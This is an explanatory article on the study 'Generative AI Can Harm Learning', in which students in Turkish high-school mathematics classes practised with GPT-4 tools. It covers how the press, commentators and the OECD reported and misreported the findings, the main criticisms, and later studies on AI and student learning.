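# How "Generative AI Can Harm Learning" was received, and how its PNAS version reframed it

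## The experiment and what the 2024 paper claimed

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working paper by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, appeared on the preprint site SSRN in July 2024, before peer review. It describes a field experiment in mathematics classes at a high school in Turkey, using GPT-4, an OpenAI model also available through ChatGPT. Students who practised with a tool much like ChatGPT did better on the practice problems than students with only textbooks and notes, but did worse than them on a later exam taken without the tool. Students who practised with a second version, designed to give hints, scored about the same on the exam as students who had no AI. A journal version followed in 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

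### The authors and their question

Four of the six authors worked at the University of Pennsylvania. Hamsa Bastani, who studies how people respond to algorithms, and Alp Sungu teach at its business school, Wharton. Osbert Bastani is a computer scientist and Haosen Ge is a data scientist. Rei Mariman is an independent researcher. Özge Kabakcı, a mathematics teacher who had chaired the mathematics department at the Turkish school, led the writing of the practice and exam problems.

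Earlier studies had mostly measured whether people get more done with generative AI, and had found that they do. Bastani and colleagues asked how using it affects people's skills. Generative AI makes mistakes, and users have trouble predicting which tasks it will get wrong, so someone has to check its work. Checking takes the skill that people build by doing the task unaided. If the tool does the task for people who are still learning it, they may produce more now but be less able to catch errors later.

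"Generative AI Can Harm Learning" uses autopilot as an analogy. It says the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommended that pilots minimise their use of autopilot to keep their flying skills. The FAA's own wording in *Manual Flight Operations* is milder. After an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors, the agency encourages operators to promote manual flying "when appropriate".

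Hamsa Bastani gave a more everyday motive in Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. Teachers were struggling with students who copied homework answers, and worried about how this affected the students' understanding. Sungu told Dolan (2026) in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that there was also little causal evidence on the question at the time.

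### How the sessions worked

The experiment ran in autumn 2023 with nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes across grades 9, 10 and 11. The researchers assigned each class to one of three groups, where it stayed for four 90-minute sessions. Together, the sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics curriculum in each grade.

The school already placed students in ordinary classes at random, so assigning whole classes still gave comparable groups of students. Honours classes were an exception, and the main analysis excludes them. A scheduling program made the assignments, because the team had only 52 laptops and some classes met at the same time.

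Every session had the same sequence:

1. The teacher reviewed a topic the class had already studied, such as combinatorics, and solved an example or two on the board.
2. Students worked through a set of problems with whatever help their group was allowed. This was the assisted practice. The control group had textbooks and notes but no devices. The other two groups also had laptops running either GPT Base, the ChatGPT-like tool, or GPT Tutor, the hint-giving one.
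3. All students put the laptops and books away and took an exam on their own. This was the unassisted exam.

For each exam problem, the teachers had written a practice problem that tested a very similar idea, so a student who understood the practice problem had a good chance of solving the one on the exam. The practice and the exam both counted towards final grades, which gave students a reason to take the practice seriously but also a reason to want the right answers by any available means. Independent graders, all master's or doctoral students in engineering or mathematics, marked the papers so that teachers' expectations of their own students would not affect the scores.

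### One problem, two tools

GPT Base and GPT Tutor both ran on GPT-4 and looked the same on screen. They differed in their prompts, the instructions that the researchers gave the model and that students could not see. The paper reproduces both prompts and the first practice problem for grade 11, which shows how much the difference in prompts mattered. Students had to find the equation of the line that passes through the point (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0.

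The GPT Base prompt is a few sentences long. It contains the problem, an instruction for GPT-4 to tutor the student through it, and the sentence "Please follow the student's instructions carefully," but not the solution. When a student asks for the answer, GPT-4 typically gives one, which may be wrong.

The GPT Tutor prompt runs to most of a page. It contains the correct answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the steps that lead there:

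- The original line has slope 2/3.
- Parallel lines have equal slopes, so the new line also has slope 2/3.
- A line with that slope through (−2, 3) satisfies y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2).
- This simplifies to y = (2/3)x + 13/3, which is the same line.

It also covers likely mistakes. If a student takes the slope to be 2, for example, GPT-4 should warn that the equation is not yet in the form where the slope can be read off directly. Above all, GPT-4 should "in no circumstances provide the student with the full solution". So when a student asks for the answer, GPT Tutor asks what they have tried and where they are stuck. If they give their own answer, GPT Tutor tells them whether it is correct. The authors call the teachers' solutions, the notes on mistakes and the ban on full solutions "safeguards" or "guardrails".

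The first problem on that session's exam was to find the equation of the line through (1, −2) perpendicular to −x + 2y = 4. A student who had worked out the practice problem would know to start by finding the slope, while one who had copied down 2x − 3y + 13 = 0 would have nothing to reuse.

Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the right answers and withheld them from students. The experiment tested these two differences only in combination, so it cannot separate their effects.

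### The scores

Bastani and colleagues put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated the effect of each tool with a regression:

score = β₁ × GPT Base + β₂ × GPT Tutor + β₃ × previous year's grades + adjustments for session, grader, grade level and teacher + error

β₁ is the average difference between students in GPT Base classes and otherwise similar students in the control group, and β₂ is the same difference for GPT Tutor classes. Adding these differences to the control group's averages and multiplying by 100 gives the following results.

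| Group | Assisted practice (out of 100) | Unassisted exam (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (+13.7) | 26.7 (−5.4) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (+36.1) | 31.7 (−0.4) |

The well-known percentages come from dividing each difference by the control group's average. For practice, 0.137 ÷ 0.284 is 48% and 0.361 ÷ 0.284 is 127%. For the exam, 0.054 ÷ 0.321 is 17%.

"17% worse" is a relative figure. Students with GPT Base scored 5.4 points out of 100 lower than the control group, not 17. The percentage is this large partly because the problems were hard (a few came from Turkish university entrance exams) and the control group earned less than a third of the marks. If the control group had averaged 70, the same 5.4 points would have been a drop of about 8%.

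Researchers use standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread, to compare results from different tests. The control group's exam scores had an SD of 0.277, so the loss was about 0.2 SD. Kraft's *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (2020) proposed benchmarks for causal studies in education. *Interpreting Effect Sizes In Education Research*, from the Shanker Institute, summarises them as counting effects from 0.05 to 0.20 SD as medium and anything from 0.20 SD up as large. That would put the GPT Base result at the border between medium and large. But the benchmarks are only a rough guide here, because they are for standardised achievement tests and this was a short teacher-written exam on the topic of the day.

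The estimate is also fairly imprecise. Its standard error of 0.022 gives a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 9.7 points, or a loss of roughly 3% to 30% relative to the control group. (The paper does not report this range or the SD figure. Both are calculated from its numbers, and the range treats the control average as exact.) The data are consistent with losses from trivial to very serious, but fit poorly with no loss. For GPT Tutor, the difference of −0.4 points is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same method gives an interval of about −3 to +2 points, so a small harm or a small benefit is possible.

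The 5.4-point loss comes from a regression, but before the experiment the authors had registered a simpler analysis, a set of t-tests comparing the groups' average scores directly. That analysis gives a GPT Base loss of 3.5 points, or about 11% of the control average, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.7. Other versions of the regression, which add survey answers as controls or bring back students the main analysis left out, give losses between 4.1 and 6.9 points. All of these analyses show a loss, but its size depends a good deal on the method.

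Sungu, one of the paper's authors, told Dolan that he had not expected AI to harm learning. In Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used A GPT-4 AI Tutor. They did Worse*, he said he had also expected GPT Tutor to beat the control group.

### What students thought they had learned

After each exam, students filled in a short survey. Those with GPT Base rated their learning and their exam performance about as highly as the control group did, even though they had scored lower. Those with GPT Tutor rated their exam performance higher than the control group rated its own, although the two groups scored about the same.

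The survey compares the groups' ratings with each other, and neither AI group reported learning significantly more than the control group. Kabakcı's summary in the American School of The Hague's *AI in the Math Classroom*, that both AI groups overestimated how much they had learned, therefore claims slightly more than the survey supports. The survey does show that students with GPT Base did not sense that they had fallen behind, which matters if teachers hope that students will notice the problem and correct it themselves.

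Students also valued the tools. In a survey, they said how many minutes of exam time they would give up to have AI help. Compared with the control group, students with GPT Base offered about two minutes more, and those with GPT Tutor nearly four more.

### Evidence for the crutch explanation

"Generative AI Can Harm Learning" attributes the GPT Base group's worse performance to students using the tool as a "crutch", getting answers from it instead of working the problems out. The paper's most direct evidence for this is the record of what students typed.

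The researchers sorted the first message each student sent about each problem, using text-clustering software and then labelling the results by hand. With GPT Base, the two most common types in every session were asking for the answer and pasting in the question, which together made up 49% to 68% of first messages, depending on the session. Explicit requests for help never exceeded 15%. Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages per problem and spent about two minutes longer with the tool than students with GPT Base, who averaged 15.5 minutes. They also asked for help or proposed their own answer more often.

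Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A student who pastes in a question may want an explanation, but "Generative AI Can Harm Learning" counts the message as superficial. Many of the requests for help in the GPT Tutor group used the same template sentence. The paper also describes these students as learning to engage more over time, yet attempted answers fell from 27% of first messages in the first session to 24% in the last. Pasted questions did fall, from 31% to 13%.

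Another possible explanation is that GPT Base misled students, since it solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time. To test this, Bastani and colleagues looked at the problems where GPT Base tended to reason wrongly. Students with GPT Base lost marks on those problems during practice but had no detectable extra loss on the matching exam problems. If they had learned the faulty reasoning, it should have hurt them on the exam too.

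"Generative AI Can Harm Learning" also compared the effects of arithmetic errors and flawed methods in the chatbot's solutions. A student who follows a worked solution should catch an arithmetic error more easily than a flawed method, but both lowered practice scores by similar amounts, as one would expect if students were copying without reading. This evidence is not conclusive, because arithmetic errors were weakly associated with lower exam scores and the experiment did not randomly assign students to copy or not. Still, the chat logs and error patterns fit the crutch explanation better than the idea that wrong answers caused most of the harm.

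### What the authors concluded

The title *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* is a claim about generative AI and learning in general, limited only by the word "can". Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report wrote that the authors chose it to make clear to parents and educators that freely available chatbots can "substantially inhibit learning".

Their discussion section makes a narrower claim. They call the results a "cautionary tale" about using GPT-based tutors in education, and warn that people may fail to learn some of the skills behind the tasks that AI makes easier. They accept that calculators and typing involved similar trade-offs, but think ChatGPT differs because it covers a much wider range of intellectual work and is often wrong. Students seemed unable or unwilling to spot its errors.

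The 2024 paper also warns in its abstract that careless deployment could reduce workers' productivity in the long term. This is a forecast, since students took the exam minutes after practicing and the experiment did not follow them into later courses or jobs. The paper says that GPT Tutor appears to "largely mitigate" the harm, and that much work remains before generative AI improves education. The 2024 title did not indicate that one of the two tools did no measurable harm. The authors later changed it to *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

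## How the press, commentators and official bodies used the finding

### The Hechinger Report column

Jill Barshay covered the working paper in a column for The Hechinger Report, a nonprofit education news organisation, under the headline "Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests". The headline alone is a claim about children in general, in any subject, but the experiment covered mathematics at one school. "Study assistant" also fits GPT Tutor better than GPT Base, and only the students with GPT Base did worse.

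The column itself is more careful. Near the top, Barshay reported the exam results of both AI groups. She explained that the paper was a draft, not yet published in a peer-reviewed journal, and that the authors might still revise it. She called it "just one experiment in another country" and wrote that more studies would have to confirm the findings, though she also noted that the experiment was large.

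Barshay's account differed from the paper on two points. She described GPT Tutor as "fine-tuned", which normally means training a model further on new examples. The researchers had only given GPT-4 longer instructions, which a teacher could also do. She also suggested that the chatbot's mistakes may have contributed to the lower scores, since its method was wrong 42% of the time and its arithmetic 8% of the time. The paper's own tests gave little support to that explanation.

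The Hechinger Report lets other outlets reprint its stories for free, and several reprinted Barshay's column. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, ran it on MindShift, its education site, and Popular Science ran it too. Stacker, a company that supplies stories to newsrooms, distributed it to local television stations, including KVIA in Texas and KTVZ in Oregon. All three broadcasters kept Barshay's headline and caveats. Stacker changed little beyond the opening, where it credited The Hechinger Report.

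The caveats survived republication, but many people who see a headline never open the article. Someone sharing the Popular Science version online asked, "Haven't we all figured out that LLMs are extremely poor learning aids?" (LLMs, or large language models, are the type of AI behind ChatGPT.) Barshay had written that the topic needed further study, but one reader replied on The Hechinger Report's site that it "does not merit further study or review" because everyone already knew AI was a crutch.

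### Headlines about tutors and long-term learning

Tech & Learning, a magazine about education technology, ran Erik Ofgang's article under the headline "High School Math Students Used A GPT-4 AI Tutor. They did Worse." Its opening paragraphs make the same claim about students who worked with "an AI tutor". Ofgang distinguished the two tools only later, when he reported that the GPT Tutor group matched the control group on the exam. A school official who read only the opening would have no reason to prefer a tool that withholds answers to one that gives them.

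The confusion starts with the 2024 abstract, where Bastani and colleagues called both tools "tutors", including the one that mimicked ordinary ChatGPT. Ofgang followed their usage, but most readers would take "AI tutor" to mean something built for teaching.

Ofgang also interviewed Alp Sungu, a co-author of the paper, who said that the problem was students using AI as an "answer machine". Sungu did not mind if people could not multiply 7 by 8 in their heads, because calculators are reliable, but he wanted them to be able to solve problems and think critically without a machine. He said that the US aviation regulator was "banning junior pilots from completely depending on autopilot". Here Sungu himself exaggerated, because the paper had described only a recommendation.

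Other outlets described the effect as long-term. Edutopia's *How AI Vaporizes Long-Term Learning* (2025) is a video page from the George Lucas Educational Foundation, with a short written summary. According to the subtitle, AI tools undermined students' "learning and retention". But students took each exam minutes after practising, so the experiment did not measure what they remembered a week or a year later. Teaching Times, a magazine for teachers, made a similar mistake when it wrote that the practice gains "did not translate into long-term learning".

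Edutopia also wrote that on the closed-book test "the scores of the students who had used AI plummeted". Both AI groups did score far lower on the exam than in practice, but they had the tool's help in practice, so a large drop may only mean that the tool had helped a lot. Judged by this drop, GPT Tutor would look more harmful than GPT Base, because its users' scores fell further. The control group's exam score is the right baseline for measuring harm, and only the GPT Base group scored measurably below it. According to an editor's note on the page, Edutopia's own AI tool helped to write the summary.

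Edutopia's later account, in *13 Powerful Studies That Tell the Story of AI* (2026), was better. It described the ChatGPT group's poor exam performance under the heading "Cutting Corners" and did not call the effect long-term. In a separate passage on well-designed tutors, it reported that students with GPT Tutor did as well as those with pencil and paper, "though not appreciably better". Readers still have to combine the two passages to get the full result. Dolan, also writing in 2026, included the missing qualifier in the headline ("unrestricted generative AI") but changed the paper's "can harm" to "harms".

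### Ethan Mollick's essay

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes the widely read AI newsletter One Useful Thing, discussed the study there in August 2024, a few weeks after the working paper appeared. His essay, *Post-apocalyptic education*, is about what schools should do now that AI can complete most homework. He cited a US survey in which 72% of school students and 82% of undergraduates had used AI for school. He argued that two illusions keep schools from reacting: teachers believe they can detect AI writing when they mostly cannot, and students do not realise that getting help with homework can stop them learning.

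Mollick's first evidence for the second illusion predates ChatGPT. A study of thousands of Rutgers University students found that doing homework improved test grades for 86% of them in 2008 but only 45% in 2017, by which time most were copying answers from the internet. He then cited the Turkish experiment to argue that AI has the same effect. The experiment is useful support because Bastani and colleagues assigned classes to groups at random, while much besides internet copying could have changed at Rutgers over nine years.

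Mollick fitted the experiment into this argument, though, by describing the practice sessions as "homework" and the test as a "final exam". Both descriptions are wrong in ways that affect what a reader would conclude.

The effect on real homework could be larger or smaller than in the experiment, where students practised in class for a limited time and the control group had no devices. Students do homework unsupervised and for as long as they like, and those without a chatbot can search the web or ask a friend. The experiment's tests came at the end of each session and covered that day's topic, whereas a final exam covers months of material and students usually revise for it. Scoring 17% worse on a final exam would suggest that AI had damaged a student's grasp of a whole course, which is much more than the experiment found.

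Later in the essay, Mollick used the same study to defend AI in schools. In the survey, 59% of teachers thought AI was positive for learning, and he agreed, provided that students use it carefully. He cited as evidence that giving students "a basic tutor prompt" raised their practice scores without lowering their exam scores. He also recommended prompts that he and others had released for teachers to adapt.

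The study supports this second use less well than the first. GPT Tutor's prompt relied on material that teachers had written for each problem, so it was not basic. A general-purpose tutoring prompt without the teachers' solutions might have given students hints towards a wrong answer. The study also found only that GPT Tutor did no measurable harm. Mollick had to cite a different study, of a large programming class at Stanford, for a positive effect on exams.

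In a reply to the essay, an economist at the University of Oklahoma described giving students unlimited access to AI for coding assignments and then testing each of them in a one-to-one conversation without it. This resembles the GPT Base group's experience, although the economist's students were older and their test was about key concepts. The economist thought the approach had worked well so far, but only with classes of 20 or fewer.

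### The debate about chatbots and the brain

The study returned to the news in June 2025, when PNAS published it. Ovalle's Washington Post article, *Is Artificial Intelligence rewiring our minds?*, included the study in a discussion of whether chatbots weaken people's thinking. The article was mainly about an MIT Media Lab experiment that recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, Google or no tools.

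Ovalle introduced the Turkish experiment right after the MIT work and "other small studies published this year", although it had nearly 20 times as many participants as the MIT study and its working paper was almost a year old. He wrote that students with "a ChatGPT-style tutor" did better than students without AI in practice but worse afterwards, and gave no percentages. Fifteen paragraphs later, when the subject had changed to how AI might support thinking if used well, he described GPT Tutor's safeguards and reported that its users did about as well as the control group when working alone. Like Mollick, he used one half of the experiment as a warning and the other as grounds for hope.

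Ovalle reported both results accurately, but the problem is that they appear alongside claims about chatbots' effects on the brain. Bastani and colleagues measured marks in mathematics, and a lower mark on one day's topic is not evidence that a chatbot has changed anyone's brain. Ovalle did include researchers' warning that nobody had yet completed a long-term study of the effects on cognition.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the article on 2 July 2025. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, summarized the Post's coverage in one sentence, saying that students with a ChatGPT-style tutor performed worse once they lost access to it. Penn Today left out the GPT Tutor result, even though four of the paper's authors work at the university.

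### The OECD's Digital Education Outlook

The finding reached education ministries through the *Digital Education Outlook 2026*, published by the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that studies and advises on public policy. The report gives two conflicting descriptions of the experiment.

In his editorial, Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, gave the practice gains for both tools, 48% for GPT Base and 127% for GPT Tutor, and then wrote that "students performed 17% worse once access was removed". This wrongly attributes the GPT Base group's loss to both groups. The error also weakens his argument that generative AI can undermine learning unless its designers build it to support skills, because the experiment's evidence for that exception is that students with GPT Tutor did not do measurably worse.

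The second description, in an overview chapter by Stéphan Vincent-Lancrin and Quentin Vidal, reports the groups separately in the text and a chart. The chapter has small errors, giving the number of sessions as six instead of four and citing the 2024 working paper although the PNAS version was already out. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal also wrote that students with GPT Tutor "enhanced their GenAI skills", which the experiment did not measure.

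One of the two conclusions they drew from the study is that doing a task well with AI does not mean that a student has learned from it. The experiment is their first and largest piece of evidence, followed by several essay-writing studies that they describe as having less statistical power. It supports the conclusion well, since both AI groups did much better during practice and neither did better on the exam.

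The other conclusion concerns GPT Tutor. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal argued that an effective learning tool should improve learning and not only practice scores, so they took the result as a hint of the "possible under-performance of self-declared 'educational' GenAI tools". Bastani and colleagues read the same exam result more generously, emphasising that the safeguards had largely removed the harm. GPT Tutor looks good compared with GPT Base but unimpressive compared with a textbook, and a school deciding whether to pay for such a tool would probably care more about the textbook. Still, GPT Tutor was a research prototype from 2023, so its result is weak evidence about the products that schools can buy now.

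The OECD's web page for the report is more optimistic, stating that educational AI tools built or used with a teaching purpose "tend to show sustained improvements in learning". GPT Tutor was built for teaching but produced no measurable improvement on the exam, so support for this claim has to come from other research. The report cites trials of an AI assistant for human tutors and of an AI tutor in a Harvard physics course, among other work.

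The OECD's policy advice also goes further than the experiment. The OECD recommends that students build skills first without generative AI, then with educational tools, and only then with general-purpose ones like ChatGPT. It urges governments to encourage the development of educational tools and to fund research on whether they work. The experiment gives a reason to be wary of handing students a tool that answers on demand, but it did not test the recommended order, because every class had already studied the topics and no group received AI earlier or later than another.

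Vincent-Lancrin made the study his first example in a keynote in Hong Kong in May 2026. His slides for *Using Generative AI in Education* give the two tools' results separately and correctly, but under the heading "Short and longer term effects of AI", where the "longer term" was the rest of a 90-minute class. One of the policy messages near the end is that students "must learn to think (without GenAI) before they learn to prompt".

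Newspapers then reported on the OECD's account of the study, and some repeated Cormann's error or added to it. Atagün wrote in the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News (*OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*) that students who had used AI performed "up to 17 percent worse" than those who had not. The 17% is an average for one group, not an upper limit for everyone who used AI. The Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore wrote that students were left with "weaker skills than before" once the assistant was off. That would mean students got worse over time, but the experiment compared different groups on the same exam. Students with GPT Base may well have learned something from practising, only less than the control group.

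### Microsoft's review for teachers

Microsoft's review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, by Kathleen Walker and Mihaela Vorvoreanu, is meant to help teachers decide when to use AI. It mentions the study by name and cites the PNAS version, whose title attributes the harm to AI "without guardrails". Walker and Vorvoreanu used the study first to argue that productivity is the wrong goal for schools. They wrote that students completed more practice exercises with AI but later scored 17% lower than the control group. Like Cormann's editorial, the passage does not limit the loss to one of the two tools.

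They cited the study again to argue that AI could widen existing gaps, writing that the weakest students suffered most when they used AI without guardrails. They later attributed this harm to a "false sense of confidence". The experiment cannot show that cause, because students rated their own learning after the exam. Their ratings can show that they misjudged how much they had learned, but not that the misjudgement lowered their scores. Bastani and colleagues blamed the harm on students copying answers.

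It is odd that Walker and Vorvoreanu omit GPT Tutor's exam result, because it would have supported their argument. They argue that adding instructions to a general-purpose chatbot is too simple a way to make a tutor, and that better tools need proven teaching strategies built in. GPT Tutor was a general-purpose chatbot with added instructions, and it did not raise exam scores.

### How many people looked at the paper

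On 11 June 2026, the paper's SSRN page showed 52,879 downloads and 183,024 abstract views, and the site ranked it 66th. A copy of the page from 25 April 2025 shows 30,041 downloads, 99,433 abstract views and a rank of 172. About 43% of the downloads came after the paper's first nine months. These figures exclude people who read it on the PNAS site, and some people who downloaded the paper may not have read it.

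The abstract had about three and a half times as many views as the paper had downloads, so many visitors probably read only the abstract. It gives the results for both tools, but the sentence about the loss is easy to misquote. In the 2024 version, Bastani and colleagues wrote that "students actually perform worse than those who never had access", and the brackets that follow are the only place where they limited this to GPT Base. Without the brackets, the sentence is nearly the same as Cormann's.

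## The main criticisms and how they have held up

### The title

Libby Hills and Owen Henkel, two former teachers who host the podcast EdTechnical, discussed the working paper in a short episode. In their episode notes, they mention disagreement over whether the results justify the "somewhat dramatic title" and whether the title reflects what is most interesting in the study. They don't name any critics, but the complaint is probably that the title describes only what happened with GPT Base.

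One case of harm is enough to make the title "Generative AI Can Harm Learning" literally true, and GPT Base was such a case. The title was still narrowed for the PNAS version. A more useful question is how typical GPT Base is.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested ordinary ChatGPT on 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. About half could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open in the browser. The rest could search the web but not use AI. Immediately afterwards, students took a five-question test with no help allowed. The group without AI got 56.3% right, and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher, a gain of 0.28 SD. The AI group broke the test rules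 more often, and excluding students who admitted doing so cuts the gain to 0.15 SD.

Contractor and Reyes also collected 14 other experiments that compared students with and without AI on an unaided test. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.29. The Turkish experiment is one of the 14, with a loss of 0.19 SD for GPT Base and 0.01 SD for GPT Tutor. The GPT Base estimate is the lowest of the 24 from these studies. Six others are below zero, but none is clearly different from zero. The average combines plain chatbots with purpose-built tutors, so it does not measure the effect of ChatGPT alone. The 2024 title describes the worst result in the set, so it does not summarize what experiments usually find.

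### A narrow task and an error-prone model

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called the experiment "a pretty narrow study". He doubted that using AI only for a practice session would be interesting or engaging, and he was unsure about the AI, which, according to the paper, often made maths errors. In another post, he considered the paper with two others on AI and learning and judged the results mixed at worst and promising at best.

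A more accurate model might not have harmed learning, since GPT Base was often wrong. When Bastani and colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it answered correctly 51% of the time. Most of its mistakes were logical errors, meaning it used a flawed method, and the rest were arithmetic errors.

The authors checked whether those errors carried over to the matching exam problems, and found little sign that they did. Their regression let the effect of GPT Base on each problem vary with its error rates:

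effect of GPT Base = a + b × logical error rate + c × arithmetic error rate

In points out of 100, the estimates were:

| | a (no errors) | b (logical errors) | c (arithmetic errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted practice | +36.2 | −44.8 | −49.2 |
| Unassisted exam | −3.5 | −2.9 | −9.9 |

GPT Base's errors had a large effect on practice scores. On a problem that GPT Base always solved, its users scored 36 points above the control group, and on one where its method always failed, they scored about 9 points below. Of the two types of error, only arithmetic errors had a statistically significant effect on exam scores, and the significance was weak. Bastani and colleagues therefore favoured the explanation that students had used GPT Base as a crutch.

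That is a reasonable reading, but the test is blunt. With the average error rates (42% logical, 8% arithmetic) put into the formula, errors account for about 2 points of the exam loss, and the other 3.5 points would remain even if GPT Base never made a mistake. But the 3.5 has a standard error of 2.7, so this remaining loss could be zero. The estimate for logical errors is also loose enough for them to explain most of the loss or none of it. (The paper does not do these sums, which follow from its coefficients.)

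GPT Base's errors may not explain the arithmetic result. They could not have affected GPT Tutor users, because GPT Tutor had the correct solutions. Yet GPT Tutor users did better on the exam problems where GPT Base's arithmetic was worse, by almost as much as GPT Base users did worse. Some other feature of those problems may be responsible.

Later experiments address the weak-model objection more directly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 American adults online for three randomised experiments. In the first two, people solved fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the correct solutions, so anyone who typed "answer?" got a right one. They then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems.

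In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the control group solved 73%. That gap exaggerated the effect, because the researchers had screened out people who could not do basic fractions, and weak participants with AI could pass the screening by copying. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%), or 0.19 SD, coincidentally the same size as the GPT Base loss. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76% and the control group 89%.

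Liu and colleagues also measured persistence by counting how often people skipped the final problems. The AI group skipped more in the first experiment (20% against 11%) and the third (8% against 1%), but the difference in the second was not significant. Participants' pay did not depend on right answers, so they had less reason to keep trying than students sitting an exam for a grade.

The harm therefore does not depend on wrong answers, and it is not limited to mathematics. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of university studies, also found no significant difference between model versions. A more accurate chatbot may even make copying more tempting, since copied answers earn better marks.

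### Brief exposure and no delayed test

The complaint that the experiment was too short combines two separate objections: students used the tools in only four sessions, and no later test measured whether the loss lasted.

Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who co-wrote "Generative AI Can Harm Learning", have since co-written a paper that raises the first objection. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) cites the Turkish experiment as an example of research with limited exposure time and limited coverage of subjects.

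Liu and colleagues found an immediate effect after 10 to 15 minutes of exposure, so brief exposure is no reason to doubt that effect. The largest body of evidence on longer exposure comes from *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China over 30 months. The students reported when they first used generative AI, and the researchers compared how their scores changed afterwards with the scores of students who never used it.

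After six months, AI users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Losses on the entrance exams took about two years to reach 24% for high school and 18% for college.

The pattern resembles the Turkish one, except that the loss was small in the first month and then grew. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that GPT Base made copying easy from the start because the researchers had loaded the problems into it, whereas the Chinese students had to learn to outsource homework to general-purpose tools. If so, a short experiment could understate the long-run harm of ordinary chatbots. However, the estimated loss from five months of use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, so students or teachers may be adapting.

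These figures need more caution than the Turkish ones because nobody assigned students to use AI. A teenager who is losing interest in school might start using a chatbot and do worse in exams for the same reason. The drop in monthly exam scores is also startlingly large, at 1.4 SD, about seven times the GPT Base loss. Part of the reason is that averaging seven to nine subjects narrows the spread of scores, which makes the drop larger in SD terms. Within single subjects, the effect is about half as large, which is still very large.

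On the second objection, even Sungu has claimed more than the experiment supports. He told Dolan that the way students use AI "fundamentally shapes what they retain", but an exam in the same class period cannot show that. He also said in the interview that "much more work is needed on long-term learning".

Two later studies did measure retention, with opposite results. Contractor and Reyes gave their students an unannounced second test about a week later. The AI group still scored 3.9 percentage points (0.21 SD) higher, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

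Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. They could not see who used AI, so they compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, while a graph problem requires reading a plot and manipulating it on screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent learning word problems fell relative to graph problems, by 27% among college students and 31% among high school students. Response times in supervised placement tests did not diverge in this way, so students had probably not just become quicker at word problems.

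To measure retention, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests. The odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems (interval 2% to 44%). In unsupervised tests, where students could consult a chatbot, the odds rose by 85%.

A 25% fall in odds is a smaller drop in scores than it may sound. If students got 80% of questions right, their odds were 4 to 1, and cutting those by a quarter gives 3 to 1, or 75% right. Jill Barshay, in a column that FutureEd republished as *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, wrote that scores had fallen from about 80% to 60% and treated this as a 25% reduction in odds, but a fall that large would cut the odds by more than 60%.

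Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, although the finding is unfavorable to its product, because ALEKS will credit students with knowledge they lack if they paste in answers from a chatbot.

### One school

Barshay cautioned early on that this was "just one experiment in another country," but the school's student body may limit how widely the finding applies as much as its location in Turkey does. In the main sample of 839 students, 77% had two parents with college degrees and 62% had private tutoring. Few schools have students with that much support. In the working paper's planned comparisons, there was little or no sign that the effects differed between kinds of student, but a single school has only a narrow range of students to compare.

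Dolan lists as limitations that the study covered only one school and one subject, and that it took place in 2023, when chatbots were still a novelty. Sungu added that "we tested one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering", a limitation that applies mainly to GPT Tutor.

Later studies cover very different students, and their results don't vary in any obvious way with wealth or country. Students in the Chinese county, where income per person is just under $6,000 a year, had large losses, while Middlebury's students, whose average SAT score was 1386, had gains.

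Bastani and Sungu joined Li and colleagues in the broadest test, which covered 55 classes with 7,200 students at 19 universities, mostly in applied science and mathematics, from spring 2025 to spring 2026. The researchers invited instructors to design AI tools for their own courses and gave them technical support. They randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term, then compared how much the two groups' exam scores had changed from earlier years. On exams without AI, students in the classes that started at once gained 0.32 SD (interval 0.06 to 0.59), or 0.26 SD when each class is counted equally.

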